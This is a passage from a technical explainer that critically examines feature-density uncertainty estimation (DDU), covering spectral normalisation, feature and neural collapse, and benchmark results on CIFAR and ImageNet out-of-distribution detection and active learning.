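The constraint has two sides. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

K_L d_I(x, x′) ≤ d_F(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U d_I(x, x′)

where d_I is a distance between inputs, d_F is a distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. A map f that satisfies this is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound, or sensitivity, rules out feature collapse. The upper bound, or smoothness, stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would make the network generalise poorly. The classifier with z = x₁ violates the lower bound, since (2, 0) and (2, 20) are 20 units apart but have identical features.

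Residual networks such as ResNets offer a way to get both bounds. They consist of blocks that add their input to their output, h(x) = x + g(x), where g is a few ordinary layers. Suppose that g has a Lipschitz constant a below 1, which means that ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ a‖x − x′‖. The difference between two outputs of the block is

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second term is at most a times as long as the first. It lengthens the difference most when it points the same way and shortens it most when it points the opposite way, so

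(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖

Without the added x there would be no lower bound, since g could be constant.

The factors multiply from block to block, so ten blocks with a = 0.5 can change a distance by any factor from 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. One pair of inputs could therefore start 50,000 times as far apart as another pair and still end up closer together.

Shrinking a direction equally for all inputs is harmless because it leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. If a network divided the second measurement by 1,000, the input (2, 20) would still lie 20 standard deviations from the mean. Shrinking distances more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones does cause harm, and these bounds are loose enough to allow it.

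### Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty

To keep a small, one has to limit how much the layers inside g stretch distances. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches them by at most a factor of σ(W), the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. ReLU never increases a distance, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Spectral normalisation sets a coefficient c and replaces W with cW/σ(W) whenever σ(W) exceeds c. Computing σ(W) exactly after every update would be slow, so it is estimated by power iteration, which multiplies a vector alternately by W and Wᵀ to turn it towards the direction that W stretches most. DDU does one power iteration step per update.

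DUQ instead uses a gradient penalty, which adds this term to the loss:

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

Here K_c is DUQ's output for class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the gradient's length towards 1 from above and below. It applies only at the training inputs, and even there the outputs can still be insensitive to any change perpendicular to the gradient. Mukhoti and colleagues prefer spectral normalisation because it is much faster and makes training more stable.

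DDU also changes the ResNet to increase sensitivity. In blocks that halve the width and height of the image grid, the shortcut that carries x normally uses only the top-left position of each 2 × 2 patch, but DDU averages all four. It also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

### What the constraint does not guarantee

Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a spectral coefficient of 3 for their Dirty-MNIST experiment. The derivation needs the product of the spectral norms in g to be below 1. With two layers limited to 3 each, a can be as large as 9, which makes 1 − a negative and the lower bound uninformative. The limit even permits g(x) = −x, for which the block outputs zero for every input. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*,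 also used validation data to choose their coefficients, which were 4 and 5. The coefficients that performed best in validation therefore don't provide the guarantee that motivated the method.

A small coefficient would not be enough either, because Wide-ResNet-28-10 reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features, and no continuous map to fewer dimensions can give every input different features. If pixel values had no limits, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem would guarantee that every sphere in pixel space, however large, contains two opposite points with identical features. Photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so a network could still give them all different features, but spectral normalisation does not specifically enforce this.

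Features that preserved pixel distances perfectly would also be a problem, because they would retain the image smoothness and contrast that made the density of raw images misleading. Haas, Yolland and Rabus describe the trade-off in *Teaching AI to Know When It Doesn’t Know*. Features that are too sensitive scatter familiar images away from their class clusters, making them look unfamiliar, while features that are too smooth place unfamiliar images close to the clusters.

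### Does the constraint improve detection?

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested whether the networks could detect the clothing images in FashionMNIST. They made the ambiguous half of Dirty-MNIST by blending pairs of digits in the latent space of a VAE.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
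| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, since ambiguous digits and clothing both had high entropy. Density did very well in the ResNet but worse than entropy in LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity and smoothness. But the networks also differ in depth and general design, and the comparison doesn't include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. Two quite different feature vectors can also have the same density, so an overlap between the densities of digits and clothing doesn't prove feature collapse.

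Their ablations on larger datasets are more informative. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has residual connections, and VGG-16, which does not, each with and without spectral normalisation. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs. The entropy column is for networks without spectral normalisation. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs.

| Network, training data | OOD data | Softmax entropy | Density, no normalisation | Density, normalisation |
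|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 85.8% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
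| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 76.7% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.1% |

Spectral normalisation made almost no difference to VGG-16, as expected from the derivation, because limiting g gives no lower bound without a residual connection. In the Wide-ResNet it usually added a point or two at most. The exception was CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, where density was worse than entropy without normalisation but better with it. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation also raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on house numbers from 77.4% to 85.4%, so it does not benefit density alone.

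Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, which they credit to the residual connections, matters more than smoothness. That is plausible, but VGG-16 is a weaker network in other ways. It was less accurate on CIFAR-10 (93.6% against 96.0%), and its softmax entropy was much worse at detecting house numbers. On CIFAR-10, density improved on entropy by more in VGG-16 than in the unnormalised Wide-ResNet. Only the CIFAR-100 results, where VGG-16's density did worse than its entropy, fit the feature-collapse explanation.

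Charpentier and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing three versions of a single type of network: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. They estimated uncertainty with the Natural Posterior Network and DUE, which attaches a Gaussian process to the features. On artificial two-dimensional data, the two constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. When the spectral coefficient was large, the network with both constraints behaved much like the one with residual connections alone.

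Reducing collapse improved detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or the Camelyon tissue images. It also made the classifiers less accurate on altered images of the known classes. One experiment trained a network on grey digits and tested it on digits with one colour channel set to zero. Colour is useless for recognising a digit, so a network that discards it can still classify the new images. A network that has to keep colour in its features can flag these images as unusual, but it is more likely to misclassify them.

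Charpentier and colleagues also tried to preserve information by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the features. This did not prevent collapse, even on the artificial data, and the reconstructed photographs lacked detail.

A result from Charpentier and colleagues casts some doubt on DDU's approach of fitting the density after training. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted a normalizing flow to its features. The density detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 44%, worse than chance, while the entropy of the predictions reached 81%. Training the network and the flow together raised the density's AUROC to 65%. DDU's Gaussians reached 87.5% on the same datasets, but with a different network and many more features. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the low score on frozen features to the difficulty of fitting a density in many dimensions, so it need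 not mean that the features had collapsed.

### Tighter clusters

If training continues well after the network classifies every training example correctly, each class's features converge towards a single point. The class means also move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them (about 96° for ten classes). Researchers call this neural collapse. It is different from feature collapse, which concerns unfamiliar inputs rather than training examples of the same class.

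Tight clusters could make density more informative. If a class's standard deviation in some direction falls from 1 to 0.1, an unfamiliar input that stays 2 units from the mean in that direction goes from 2 standard deviations away to 20. But this benefit disappears if the network shrinks the input's distance from the mean by the same factor.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) tested the idea using DDU's own models in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They applied L2 normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its length, so that the classifier could use only the vector's direction. This brought on neural collapse much earlier. They trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. After 60 passes through the training data, the average AUROC on house numbers was 93.8%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary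 DDU after 350 passes. The lowest AUROC among the 15 networks rose from 87.7% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.7%. For ResNet-50, the average AUROC fell by a point on house numbers but rose from 87.1% to 89.4% on CIFAR-100.

They also tried L2 normalisation with and without DDU's other changes, again with 60 passes and house numbers as the OOD data.

| Other changes to ResNet-18 | Without L2 normalisation | With L2 normalisation |
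|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Average pooling and leaky ReLU | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Both | 91.2% | 93.8% |

L2 normalisation helped in every row. Spectral normalisation added one or two points in networks without L2 normalisation and almost nothing in networks with it. The changes meant to increase sensitivity lowered the AUROC in networks without L2 normalisation. However, 60 passes are too few for those networks to reach full accuracy, and their results varied widely between random starts. In the last row, the 15 networks without L2 normalisation ranged from 84.8% to 95.3%, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence of an effect.

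It is less clear that neural collapse caused the improvement. Haas and colleagues took partly trained networks without L2 normalisation and continued training them on a loss made up only of neural collapse measures. After two passes, AUROC had risen by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.8 for networks that continued with cross-entropy. But nearly all of them were past their peak AUROC after five passes, and no measure of neural collapse predicted which networks detected house numbers best.

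In a later version of the paper, Haas and colleagues ranked the test images by density and counted the foreign images in the top 10,000, a cutoff equal to the number of CIFAR-10 images in the test. After twenty passes of training on neural collapse alone, the count had risen by more than 500. The network had begun to pull foreign images into the class clusters along with the familiar ones, so too much neural collapse can produce feature collapse.

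In a follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), the same researchers acknowledge that the connection to neural collapse in their first paper was not clear. They again trained with L2 normalisation, but scored each image by the length of its feature vector before normalisation, treating images with short vectors as unfamiliar. With ResNet-18 and 60 passes, this length detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4% and CIFAR-100 with 88.7%. The density of the normalised features had reached 93.8% and 88.1%.

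Their explanation is that when the loss depends only on the direction of z, its gradient is perpendicular to z, and a perpendicular step makes a vector longer. Images that share many features with the training set should get more of these steps and end up with longer vectors. This agrees with Pearce and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors. But differences in length can also make detection worse. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes recent methods in which giving all feature vectors the same length after training significantly improved detection by Mahalanobis distance.

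*NECO*, which builds a detection method on this work, suggests another reason why neural collapse might help. It reports that, as training proceeds, the features of unfamiliar images become closer to perpendicular to those of the training classes. Familiar features vary little in these perpendicular directions, so even a small component of an unfamiliar feature along them gives a large Mahalanobis distance.

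### Features that the classifier had no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier has to learn only what separates its own classes from each other, which may not include what separates them from a class it has never seen. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because their features largely overlapped with those of cats. Ears and fur, which dogs also have, are enough to tell a cat from a truck.

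The network's residual connections did not prevent the overlap, and a stricter bi-Lipschitz constraint would probably not help much. It would stop the network from giving a dog exactly the same features as a cat, but the dog's features would still have high density if they lay no farther from the cat cluster than those of ordinary cats. A photograph of a dog may be closer in pixels to a photograph of a cat than two photographs of cats are to each other, and features that preserved pixel distances would keep the dog closer.

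The example is deliberately hard, since a network needs only coarse features to tell three very different classes apart. To see whether broader training solves the problem, Li, Lu and colleagues examined two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. For each network and each of three foreign datasets, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate familiar features from foreign ones. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the foreign examples. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two.

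Their claim that the oracle's remaining error is irreducible for any method based on features is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features formed a round cluster and foreign ones surrounded it on all sides, the oracle would do no better than chance, while a Gaussian density could separate them perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore only a rough guide to how much information the features lack.

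A difference that the features preserve can also be hard to detect from density if most directions are uninformative. Suppose that familiar features are Gaussian and that an unfamiliar class differs from them by 5 standard deviations in one direction only. The Mahalanobis distance in that direction alone separates the two with an AUROC above 0.999. Adding 31 uninformative directions lowers the AUROC to about 0.95, and adding 639, as in a network with 640 features, lowers it to about 0.69. The shift adds 25 to the expected squared distance, but with 640 features that distance has a standard deviation of about 36 among familiar inputs.

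Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much this matters in real networks. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and foreign features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so their features contained most of the information the oracle used.

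The gain depended on having the foreign data in advance. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for one foreign dataset improved detection of that dataset but made detection of the other two considerably worse. Choosing directions from familiar data alone did not solve the problem. The spread of familiar features shows which directions vary within the training set, but not how an unknown class will differ from it.

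A broader training task may still leave more useful directions in the features, although Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models and datasets do not remove the underlying mismatch. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to classify CIFAR-100 after pretraining them on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. ImageNet pretraining raised the density's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 66% to 92%, a much larger gain than spectral normalisation produced in any of DDU's ablations. ImageNet has no class for house numbers, so the network could detect them as out-of-distribution without having learned that category.

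## How well does feature density perform on image benchmarks?

In the paper that introduced DDU, feature density detected images from outside the training distribution about as well as an ensemble of five networks. A later independent benchmark produced similar results on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, density has often done worse than an ordinary softmax output, and it is poor at identifying wrong predictions.

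### The original results

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and averaged their results over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC for three foreign datasets.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five-network ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
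| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

DDU clearly beat softmax entropy, by the widest margin on house numbers. Its lead over the ensemble there was smaller than the variation between runs, so the two are best treated as tied. On CIFAR-100, the closest of the three datasets to CIFAR-10, the ensemble's predictive entropy did slightly better than DDU, and SNGP came within 0.2 points of DDU. The ensemble also classified CIFAR-10 slightly more accurately than DDU (96.6% against 96.0%).

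The pattern was similar for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With Tiny ImageNet as the foreign dataset, DDU scored 83.1%, the ensemble 83.0%, softmax entropy 81.5% and SNGP 78.9%. DUQ is missing because its training did not converge.

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained larger networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. The ensembles in this experiment had three members.

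| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.4% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| VGG-16 | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.6% |

DDU performed better than the ensemble with both residual networks and worse with VGG-16, which fits Mukhoti and colleagues' view that residual connections matter.

The comparison with softmax entropy is much less informative. ImageNet-O includes only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to some ImageNet class, which puts any score based on softmax confidence at a disadvantage. DDU's result is also weak, at less than ten points above chance with a ResNet-50.

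### Choosing what to label

Active learning tests a measure of epistemic uncertainty more directly than OOD detection does. A model trained on a few labelled examples scores its uncertainty on each example in a large unlabelled pool, a person labels the examples with the highest scores, and the model trains again with these added. If the score measures the uncertainty that more data can remove, the model should need fewer labels to become accurate.

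Mukhoti and colleagues started training a ResNet-18 on 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five per round. The network needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy with softmax entropy as the score, and 160 with DDU's density. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 labels with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy, but required training three networks after every round.

They then filled the pool with 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 clear ones. Softmax entropy is high for ambiguous digits, so selecting by it keeps picking digits whose labels teach the network little. Accuracy with this method peaked at about 50%, while DDU reached 70% with 240 labels. The ensemble's mutual information also did well, but SNGP, DUQ and the feature density of a VGG-16 all did much worse. A sixty-to-one ratio of ambiguous to clear digits is extreme, but it isolates the failure DDU was meant to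 avoid.

These experiments stopped at 300 labels, or about 30 per class, while a ResNet-18 has 512 features. Every class's covariance matrix was therefore singular throughout, and the density must have depended heavily on how the software handled singular matrices. The experiments also didn't include random selection of examples as a baseline, which later proved hard to beat.

The *probly* benchmark, published in November 2026, included both random selection and margin sampling, which picks the examples where a plain network's two highest class probabilities are closest. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all rounds. The letters dataset contains numerical measurements of capital letters, and the synthetic dataset contains artificial points in five classes.

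| Selection rule | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain network | 93.4% | 87.5% | 79.4% |
| Margin, plain network | 95.9% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| DDU density | 94.3% | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| Ten-network ensemble, mutual information | 96.0% | 78.3% | 84.3% |

On CIFAR-10, density was two points better than random selection but no better than margin sampling with an ordinary network. DDU's own softmax entropy did slightly better than both (81.9%). The ensemble led mainly because it was a better classifier; even with random selection, it matched the ordinary network with margin sampling.

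On the synthetic data, choosing by density was 18 points worse than choosing at random. One likely reason is that the pool contains hundreds of thousands of points, so the few with the lowest density are extreme outliers, and labelling them provides little information about the regions where most test points fall. Too few labels per class may also have made the density unreliable, although density still beat random selection on the letters data, which had the same problem. The classifier for both tabular datasets was also a simple network with two hidden layers, rather than a residual network of the kind DDU was designed for.

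On the synthetic data, mutual information, another epistemic score, also did worse than random selection. Across methods, total uncertainty usually did at least as well as the epistemic part alone. The developers of *probly* suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is useful because it is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help to place the boundary. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so requesting labels near a boundary wastes few of them, whereas in the pool of ambiguous digits it wastes nearly all of them. The value of separating the two uncertainties therefore depends on how much of the pool is inherently ambiguous, which a user may not know in advance.

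### Knowing when a prediction is wrong

A detector could identify house numbers as foreign images perfectly without using the classifier's predictions, so success on this task doesn't show that it can detect the classifier's mistakes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether single-network methods give wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones as the images gradually change. They call this property calibration, although it concerns only how predictions are ranked, not whether probabilities match frequencies.

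The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. Other experiments tested semantic segmentation, in which a network classifies every pixel of an image. These used corrupted street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator in which the sun gradually set and rain grew heavier.

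In the next table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. MC dropout runs one network several times, switching off random parts each time, and compares the predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
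| Deep ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DDU density | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

DDU's density did worse than softmax entropy on all four datasets, by at least eight points, and slightly worse than chance on CARLA. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only single-network method to beat softmax entropy consistently, but in their results SNGP scored a fraction of a point below softmax entropy on CARLA.

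The earlier two-dimensional example shows why density can fail at this. Density is much higher at (2, 0), where any prediction has an even chance of being wrong, than at (8, 6), where the second class is almost certain if the Gaussians still describe the data that far out. If we rank predictions by density, the one at (2, 0) wrongly appears safer. Postels and colleagues similarly explain that features carry some information about whether a prediction is correct, but also unrelated information. SNGP does better because it derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities.

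The CARLA result probably has a similar cause. At dusk, almost every pixel's features differ from those of the midday training images, but the network may still recognise most of the road and sky. Density then mainly reflects how unusual each part of the scene looks, while the network's mistakes may be elsewhere, such as along the edges of objects.

This is a fair test of density as a predictor of errors, but not of DDU as designed. DDU uses density first and entropy second, and has no rule for combining them into one ranking. Adding them works poorly because the density term is usually much larger and dominates the sum. The *probly* benchmark avoided the problem by using DDU's softmax entropy whenever the task was to reject doubtful predictions. On ImageNet, DDU then scored 0.928 on the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. The plain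 network scored 0.927, but density played no part in DDU's score.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly each method regularises its features, training on MNIST and testing on rotated digits. For DDU, stronger regularisation was not clearly associated with a better ranking. This is weak evidence against spectral normalisation, because the network was small and fully connected, and apparently lacked the residual connections needed for a lower bound on distances. Of the four methods, only the one that trains features from which the input can be reconstructed showed a clear benefit from stronger regularisation.

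Their networks were also less accurate than DDU's original ones, at about 88% on CIFAR-10 instead of 96%. More accurate networks might give a better density, but softmax entropy did far better than density with networks that were no more accurate.

### Does density separate the two uncertainties?

DDU is also meant to produce two scores that measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether uncertainty scores do this across 19 methods, 18 of which could be run on ImageNet. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained each method for 50 passes through the data and repeated its best configuration with five random seeds.

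The two parts of the entropy decomposition are strongly correlated in practice. Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous images are rarer in the training set and the network has learned less about them. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet, but every correlation they observed there was at least 0.78.

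The decomposition does not apply to DDU, which takes its two scores from separate models. The closest evidence is a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis distance was also nearly unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, which Mucsányi and colleagues used as the true aleatoric uncertainty. For most other methods, the correlation with human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46.

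A low correlation between two uncertainty scores proves little unless each score also tracks its own kind of uncertainty, because two random scores would be uncorrelated too. The Mahalanobis score ranked first among the 18 methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, so it did track epistemic uncertainty, as far as OOD detection can measure it. But it was the only method trained on examples of the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage vanished when the severity rose by one level.

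DDU, which needs no such examples, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. These results support using separate models for the two kinds of uncertainty, but they don't show that DDU's density models epistemic uncertainty well. DDU's softmax probabilities did much better, with the third-lowest calibration error of the 18 methods after temperature scaling.

DDU's last place is surprising because, in a similar test on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues found that it detected corrupted images better than softmax entropy and the other single-network methods. Mucsányi and colleagues found many such reversals. On nine of their thirteen tasks, the correlation between method rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5, so a good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of a good result on ImageNet.

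### The same methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The *probly* benchmark compared more than 20 methods on both datasets, this time using images from outside the training classes instead of corrupted photographs. For CIFAR-10, its developers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs. The near-OOD dataset was CIFAR-100, and the four far-OOD datasets were MNIST, house numbers, textures and photographs of places.

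The ImageNet experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned for 20 epochs. The two near-OOD datasets were SSB-hard, which contains 49,000 images from classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, and NINCO, which contains 5,879 images individually checked by people to make sure they show no ImageNet object. The far-OOD images were wildlife photographs from the citizen-science site iNaturalist and images of textures. All results are averages over three runs.

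| Method | Networks | CIFAR-10: near / far | ImageNet: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 87.2% / 91.2% | 77.7% / 77.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 87.4% / 91.9% | 78.8% / 80.3% |
| DDU | 1 | 89.9% / 93.5% | 68.1% / 79.8% |
| SNGP | 1 | 84.7% / 88.4% | 75.2% / 76.7% |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 83.7% / 88.7% | 54.7% / 56.4% |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 10 | 90.1% / 92.8% | 78.3% / 82.0% |
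| Credal wrapper | 10 | 91.8% / 95.2% | 80.0% / 82.8% |

The CIFAR-10 results largely confirm the original claims. DDU was the best single-network method on both near and far data. It scored slightly below the ensemble on near data and slightly above it on far data, even though this ensemble had ten members instead of five.

On ImageNet, DDU was still two points better than the plain network on far data, but almost ten points worse on near data, where only two methods in the benchmark scored lower. Even temperature scaling beat DDU on both.

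Feature density matches a deep ensemble when the ensemble is scored by mutual information, the usual choice, but not when it is scored by the credal wrapper. The wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. It then considers every distribution within those limits and measures the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among them. Changing only the score in this way raised the far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 95.2%, well above DDU.

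SNGP did worse than the plain network in all four columns, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had found it better than softmax entropy on two of their three CIFAR-10 tests. The choice of uncertainty score may again explain part of the difference. The benchmark used mutual information estimated from 100 samples of SNGP's output, while Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction.

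Posterior Network was barely better than chance on ImageNet and did worse than the plain network at rejecting doubtful predictions (0.879 against 0.927). Its normalising flows work only with a few features, and the benchmark gave it 16 to represent a thousand classes. Postels and colleagues had already found that using so few features reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100, where it reached 52% while most other methods reached about 61%.

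Results from an independent benchmark can also misrepresent a method. On CIFAR-10, the Natural Posterior Network scored 25.6% on near data and 22.0% on far data, so it ranked images from outside the dataset as much more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. A fault in training or implementation is a more likely explanation than a real property of the method. DDU's good results on CIFAR-10 make such a basic error unlikely in its case, but they do not rule out a problem specific to ImageNet.

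### Why did DDU get worse?

Applying spectral normalisation late probably does not explain the ten-point shortfall on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it applied from the start of training, but the ImageNet weights came from a network trained without it, so it could act only during the 20 passes of fine-tuning. The *probly* paper gives a limit of 6 for SNGP's spectral norms and no value for DDU's, so it is unclear how much effect the constraint had. But in the ablations by Mukhoti and colleagues, removing spectral normalisation altogether usually lowered scores by only a point or two.

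The covariance matrices are a better candidate. CIFAR-10 provided about 4,500 training images per class for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, which is enough to invert each class's matrix. ImageNet has only about 1,281 per class for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the matrices are singular and the density depends on how the software corrects them. Mucsányi and colleagues used the same type of network and the same dataset, so their DDU had the same problem.

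Singular covariance matrices cannot be the whole explanation, because they also occurred when Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, where DDU still did better than softmax entropy. Using one covariance matrix for all classes could test the explanation, since ImageNet's 1.28 million images are more than enough to estimate it. The Mahalanobis score uses such a shared matrix and is included in the *probly* library, but the published ImageNet results omit it. Mucsányi and colleagues reported the Mahalanobis score, but it was trained on corrupted images, which makes the comparison uninformative.

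The results also depend on the foreign images. Even a person would struggle to tell much of SSB-hard from ImageNet's own classes, and the classifier's features may not distinguish them either, as with the cats and dogs in the earlier example. Softmax entropy can still detect some of these images. If an animal resembles two known breeds, the classifier may split the probability between them, which raises the entropy even though the feature density stays high.

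The original ImageNet experiment is consistent with this pattern. ImageNet-O also shows objects from outside the ImageNet classes, and DDU's AUROC on it was 59.4% with a ResNet-50, lower than its 68.1% in the *probly* benchmark. DDU beat softmax entropy on ImageNet-O because softmax entropy fell to chance on images selected to fool it. On near-OOD images without that selection, the plain network scored 77.7%.

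### Near and far images in practice

On ImageNet, DDU's AUROC was almost 12 points higher for far OOD images than for near ones, while the plain network's hardly changed. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the mixture of near and far images. AUROC is an average over OOD images, so the AUROC for any mixture is the weighted average of the near and far results. With the *probly* figures, DDU would beat the plain network only if more than about 83% of the OOD images were far. The ensemble would beat DDU for any mixture.

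A wildlife classifier faces near-OOD images when it meets a species missing from its training set, and far-OOD images when a camera fault produces nothing but static. The *probly* developers recommend deep ensembles for users who need good results on every task and call DDU a sound alternative when efficiency matters. DDU needs only a single network, which took about 3 hours to train on ImageNet in their benchmark, compared with about 25 for an ensemble. But for a wildlife classifier that meets unfamiliar species, their ImageNet results support using the plain network, which takes no longer to train than DDU.

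## Does feature density work with large pretrained models and language models?

A small supervised network often lacks the features that would distinguish a new class, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Pretraining on a broader dataset teaches a network many more distinctions, so its feature density may help detect more of the unfamiliar inputs.

### Vision transformers

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) provided early evidence in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. They fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100 and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images. The best version reached an AUROC of 96%, against 85% for the best earlier method. When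 the researchers tried the task themselves, they also scored about 96%.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports the same test on a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100. Those results are in the first row of the table, and the other rows come from Fort and colleagues.

| Network | Pretraining | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
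|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | None | 80.1% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | ImageNet-21k | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT | Images without labels | 81.3% | 88.8% |

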